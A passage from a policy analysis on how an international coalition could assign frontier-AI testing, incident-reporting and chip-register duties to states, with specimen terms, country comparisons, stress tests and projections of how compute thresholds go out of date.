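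The argument that home states should do more is hard to deny. But a coalition runs into trouble if it turns that into a list, because a list like Kyoto's goes out of date and gives the states on it a reason not to join. Money would also be a bad basis for deciding which states should do more. In the same figures, Chinese private investment was only $12.4 billion, about a twenty-third of the American total, although Chinese models were only months behind. State funding probably explains some of that difference.

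The coalition can assign the extra duties to any state with the legal power to carry them out, rather than to a fixed list of states. Any state with legal authority over a frontier developer would have to let qualified testers in. Today that would mostly affect the United States and China, but it would apply to South Korea or the United Arab Emirates once one of their companies reached the frontier. The argument for heavier duties therefore survives, but it does not justify assigning them permanently to particular states.

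#### A privileged class of home states

One argument for privileging states with frontier AI developers is that weak terms the United States and China accept might protect people better than strict terms they reject. Hatz describes an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the spread of weapons. On that view, an AI agreement will also have to serve the leading powers' interests. Another argument is that giving fewer governments access to dangerous models would mean fewer chances for theft.

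A milder version would start with friendly states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share chip technology and restrict adversaries' access. Within the United States, he wants third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models. These domestic rules would be much stricter than those the nuclear treaty applies to its five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the coalition could start without waiting for China.

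Ryan replies that a club cannot verify what happens in the countries it leaves out, and that excluded states have little reason to follow rules they did not help write. History from the early nuclear age supports his argument. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research that Hatz reviews. A democratic coalition may still be a useful start, because allies can test one another's models now, but it should not offer a rival terms that keep it permanently behind.

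An exemption from testing is much harder to defend, even on grounds of secrecy, because companies have security weaknesses of their own. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no developer had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff. Developers may have improved since then, but a home state still could not reasonably treat foreign testers as the only threat to the weights.

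Reserved board seats could be a less harmful privilege for leading states. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the ten countries that the previous board judges most advanced in nuclear technology, and those seats can change hands. An AI coalition could reserve some seats for its leading states in the same way and still test their models as strictly as anyone else's. This might satisfy a great power that wants influence, though probably not one that wants exemption from testing.

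#### Duties that follow the activity

Attaching duties to training, hosting and deployment puts them where the danger arises and solves most of the graduation problem. CSIS found that California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act already do something similar for companies by placing obligations only on model developers. Such a rule also applies equally to rival states, so neither has to accept a lower status.

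The main objection is that the activities overlap. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes the boundary between developers and deployers as a Gordian knot, because companies often build products on another company's model. Suppose a French hospital software company retrains an American model on rented computers in Malaysia and sells the product to a ministry in Kenya. If a rule gave each state one role, it would be unclear who should test the product. It would be better to divide responsibilities by what each party can control. The American developer would supply the tests of the original model, the French company would test its changes, the Malaysian operator would protect the weights, and the Kenyan ministry would refuse to buy without the results.

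A second problem is that the rule may make a poor state responsible for a training run that its officials don't understand. A dangerous model can then go untested unless the coalition provides an institute that can do the work and a fund like the Montreal Protocol's to pay for it.

Activity-based duties also depend on someone noticing the activity, which is fairly easy for a large training run but not for a few hours of retraining. Testers would therefore still have to try removing an open model's safeguards before its developer published the weights.

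This position holds up best against the five questions, though it would need shared tests and paid help to work in poorer states. A role-based rule offers home states fairer terms than a named list would, but an unwilling one could still refuse. Washington could object to a computing threshold that covered mainly American companies, and Beijing to a capability test that seemed designed for Chinese open models.

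## A worked example: one set of entry terms applied to six states

Duties that follow the activity came out best among the four positions, but a principle is easier to agree on than specific terms. The terms below are an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed them. They apply to any *covered model*, meaning one that was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations or does as well as such a model on the coalition's tests for dangerous abilities.

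**Every member must:**

- name an office that answers other members' warnings at any hour
- make companies report a serious AI incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and warn any affected member within another 24
- have a law that lets the government restrict a covered model, and keep out of its own hospitals and ministries any covered model that no member's institute has tested

**A member with more than 3,000 H100 chips, or their equivalent, at one site or several linked sites must also:**

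- keep a register of the chips, the tenants and the tenants' owners
- refuse any training run for a covered model until the developer agrees to independent testing

**A member whose law governs the developer of a covered model must also:**

- have testers independent of the developer examine the model before the developer's own staff use it, again before release, and every six months while it stays in use
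- give the methods and results to the other members' institutes
- let another member's testers examine the model on the developer's premises, after a delay of no more than 30 days

Three thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in three months and draw about five megawatts. If the reporting deadlines had run from the day OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, Australia would have learned of it by 16 August instead of 10 September, but the deadlines would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

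### What six states would owe on the first day

Published assessments of testing capacity are limited. The World Internet Conference study covers the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but not Malaysia or Sierra Leone. It rates each country on 22 indicators using public documents and gives no overall scores. A Beijing institute co-led the study, which could have influenced its ratings of China. The study also counts EU law as French law and warns that a country may have arrangements that the researchers couldn't find.

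It found that few of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents or controlling deployment, the duties in the specimen that look lightest. At least seven of the 13 high-income countries lacked the first and at least eight lacked the second, so Sierra Leone would be one of many states without them.

| State | Duties on the first day | What it has | Main gaps, on public evidence |
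|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All | A testing centre with early access to leading models | A legal duty on developers to admit testers; shared results |
| China | All | Binding rules on generative AI services; several bodies that test models | A single official institute; a practice of admitting foreign testers |
| France | All, if a Mistral model is covered | An institute in the international testing network; the EU's AI Act | Power over models that a developer uses only internally |
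| UAE | Shared and hosting duties, plus home-state duties if a Falcon model is covered | Authority over a few very large sites | A place in the testing network; a right to examine tenants' models |
| Malaysia | Shared and hosting duties | Recent practice in giving orders to data centres | Checks on what tenants compute; a place in the testing network |
| Sierra Leone | Shared duties | A signature on the Paris Declaration | Testers, and probably the law and staff for the shared duties |

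The American centre has the best access of any institute in the table, but it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which had raised doubts about its independence. The centre meets the specimen's requirement that testers be independent of the developer, but the specimen does not require independence from a government that wants its companies to win. A House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Sharing results with other members' institutes could probably start sooner, since that mostly requires a change of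 position by the administration.

The definition covers capability as well as computation because of China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Developers with less hardware have good reason to get more capability from each operation. A definition based on computation alone could therefore miss a Chinese model nearly as capable as a covered American one.

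France can leave much of the work to the European Commission, but it would need its own law to cover models that a developer never puts on the market. It is also funding research on evaluation. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria, the national computing research institute, has begun a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. The programme should produce better tests, but it doesn't oblige Mistral to take them.

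The amount of work for the two hosts depends on how many sites they have. Hosting duties begin at five megawatts. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would far exceed that, but they belong to one project. Malaysia has approved 117 projects, which average about 200 megawatts each at full demand, and nearly all would exceed the threshold. Many of them will serve shopping sites and social media, so officials would have to ask each operator which chips it has. Cai and Guan describe South-East Asia's regional bloc as inclined to balance outside rules, and the UAE as wanting to shape its own. If they are right, Malaysia might accept a ready-made register, while the UAE might ask to help write it.

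Cai and Guan put most African Union states in a group that gives priority to development. They cite a count of about 260 data centres in all of Africa, under 6% of the American total. Sierra Leone could name a contact office within days. A law to restrict models would take longer, and the coalition could allow for this delay with a short grace period and a testing fund. If the coalition published a list of tested models, Sierra Leone could keep untested ones out of its hospitals from the start.

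### Four stress tests

#### A developer moves its training to Johor

Suppose an American company doesn't want to wait for testers before its staff can use a model, so it books its next training run in Malaysia. If both countries are members, the move doesn't avoid the wait. Malaysia must refuse the run until the company agrees to testing, and the United States is still responsible for the tests because its law governs the company wherever the chips are. If the company sets up a Malaysian subsidiary to develop the model, Malaysia also takes on the home-state duties.

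Malaysia might leave the coalition to win the contract. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for a different kind of agreement, one that limits AI development. That is about the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The same notice would work here, because a three-month run that began on the day Malaysia gave notice would end with a month of membership left, enough for a first round of tests.

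The sample terms have much less effect if the training run takes place in a country that never joined. An American company would still be bound by its American duties there. If the company were also based outside the coalition, members could only refuse to buy the model.

#### A firm in Freetown retrains an open-weight model

Suppose a small company in Sierra Leone downloads a Chinese open-weight model, retrains it to advise nurses in Krio, and sells it to clinics. Both the original and the retrained version do well enough on the tests to be covered models, so Sierra Leone is now a home state. It must find independent testers before the company's staff use the model, repeat the tests every six months, and admit foreign testers to an office that may hold ten people.

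This is absurd, so the specimen needs another clause: *If a member's institute has tested a model, a retrained copy needs only a comparison with the original, and any member's institute may carry out that comparison.* The full duties would apply again only if the comparison found new dangerous abilities. If China stayed out and no member had tested the original, one institute could test it for all members.

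The extra clause helps honest firms but does nothing about a criminal, who may not need a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. No host state's register would include a computer with such a card. Members would depend on the original developer's home state to have the model tested with its safeguards removed before publication, and a home state outside the coalition would have no obligation to them to do so.

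#### The UAE gains a frontier developer

Suppose a state-backed Emirati company finishes training its first covered model in Abu Dhabi in March 2027. The UAE already had hosting duties, so the company had agreed to testing before the run began. The home-state duties then apply without a vote. The UAE does not need its own institute by March, because the specimen requires independent testers but does not specify which country they must come from. Singapore's institute could do the testing.

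Using foreign testers might even be better. If an Emirati institute examined the model, the same government would back both the model and its testers. The specimen should therefore require another member's institute to lead the testing whenever a government owns or backs the developer. The UAE might find this insulting, but the rule would apply equally to a state-backed developer in China or France.

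#### The United States stays out and its companies sign

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accept the terms, as they accepted the Paris Declaration, but the US government does not. No member's law governs these companies, so no member is obliged to ensure that they test models before internal use and release, or that they share the results. The companies could do all of this voluntarily, but only if the US government let them. *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reported that in September the government refused to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models. It later changed its position, but could refuse again.

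Members would keep some protection. They could refuse to put an untested model in a hospital, and hosts could refuse an untested company's training run, though the UAE would find that very hard. Members could not use the American centre's results instead while it publishes nothing. An agent that a company used only inside its own offices in California would remain as far beyond their reach as before the Medicare breach.

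Redrafting the terms can't fix this, because the missing power belongs to a state that hasn't joined. The coalition could at least have the companies promise to tell members whenever a government order stops them from admitting testers. Members would then know which models were untested and why, unless the order also barred the companies from disclosing it.

### How quickly the numbers go out of date

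The specimen relies on two computing lines, 10²⁵ operations and 3,000 chips. Both would be badly out of date within two years.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls 169-fold over two years. This is the cost of getting an existing level of performance out of a model, not of training a new frontier model. Spending at the frontier is rising. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, though part of that pays for serving customers.

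The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. The direction is the same under all of them:

| Yearly fall | Fall over two years | Cost in December 2028 of AI work that costs $1 million in December 2026 | Chips needed then to run what fills 3,000 now |
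|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 25-fold | $40,000 | 120 |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | $10,000 | 30 |
| 13-fold | 169-fold | about $5,900 | about 18 |

The last column assumes that the number of chips needed falls as fast as the price. This probably overstates the drop in chips, because competition and cheaper hardware account for some of the fall in price. Even so, a country with no site above the line in 2026 could, by the end of 2028, be running models as capable as those run above the line in 2026, at the same scale, in a few unregistered rooms. It would then be a host in every important respect but would still fall outside the class.

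Training requirements change more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, it would fall ninefold in two years, so a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2028, and about 330 chips could do the work of 3,000.

Reviewing the chip line every six months and the operations line every year would keep the two about equally accurate. The cost of running a given capability falls 13-fold a year, or about 3.6-fold in six months, while the computation needed for training falls threefold in a year.

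The old numbers should stay in force past the review date until members agree on new ones. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing for that day. Lowering the chip line also stops making sense at some point, because a register of every room with 18 chips would mostly list universities. Members would then do better to keep the line for training and rely on tests of the models themselves for everything else.

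### The same tests under a fixed list

Now suppose that in December 2026 the coalition had instead adopted a list naming the United States, China and France. Those three states would have to ensure that every covered model trained on their territory is tested, while the other states would have only the shared duties. As under the climate convention, no state could be added to the list without its consent.

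The American company that books a run in Johor now gets what it wanted:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Under the specimen | Under the fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The company books the chips | Malaysia demands agreement to testing | Malaysia owes nothing |
| February to April | Training | The register shows the tenant and the chips | No register |
| May | The company's staff start using the model | Independent testers have examined it | Nobody outside the company has examined it |
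| July | Release | Members have two sets of results | Members start testing as customers |
| December | Annual meeting | Members review the numbers | Members ask Malaysia to join the list, and it can refuse |

One advantage of the list is that nobody has to count chips or operations to know each state's obligations. Better drafting would also fix this particular failure. If the listed states had to test every covered model their companies trained, anywhere in the world, the United States would be responsible for the run in Johor.

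That repair would not cover the Emirati developer, because the UAE isn't on the list. The developer's model could go into use in March 2027 with no outside test, and members could not raise the matter until December. By then, if costs kept falling 13-fold a year, others could match the model's performance for about a seventh of the original cost. The UAE would also have to agree to be listed, and there is little reason to expect it to volunteer. South Korea and Qatar kept lighter duties under the ozone treaty long after they became rich.

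A fixed list can also be wrong about a state that no longer has a frontier developer. If Mistral stopped training models and only rented out computers, France would stay on the list with nothing to test. That mistake would do France very little harm, while leaving the UAE off the list would let an untested frontier model go into use.
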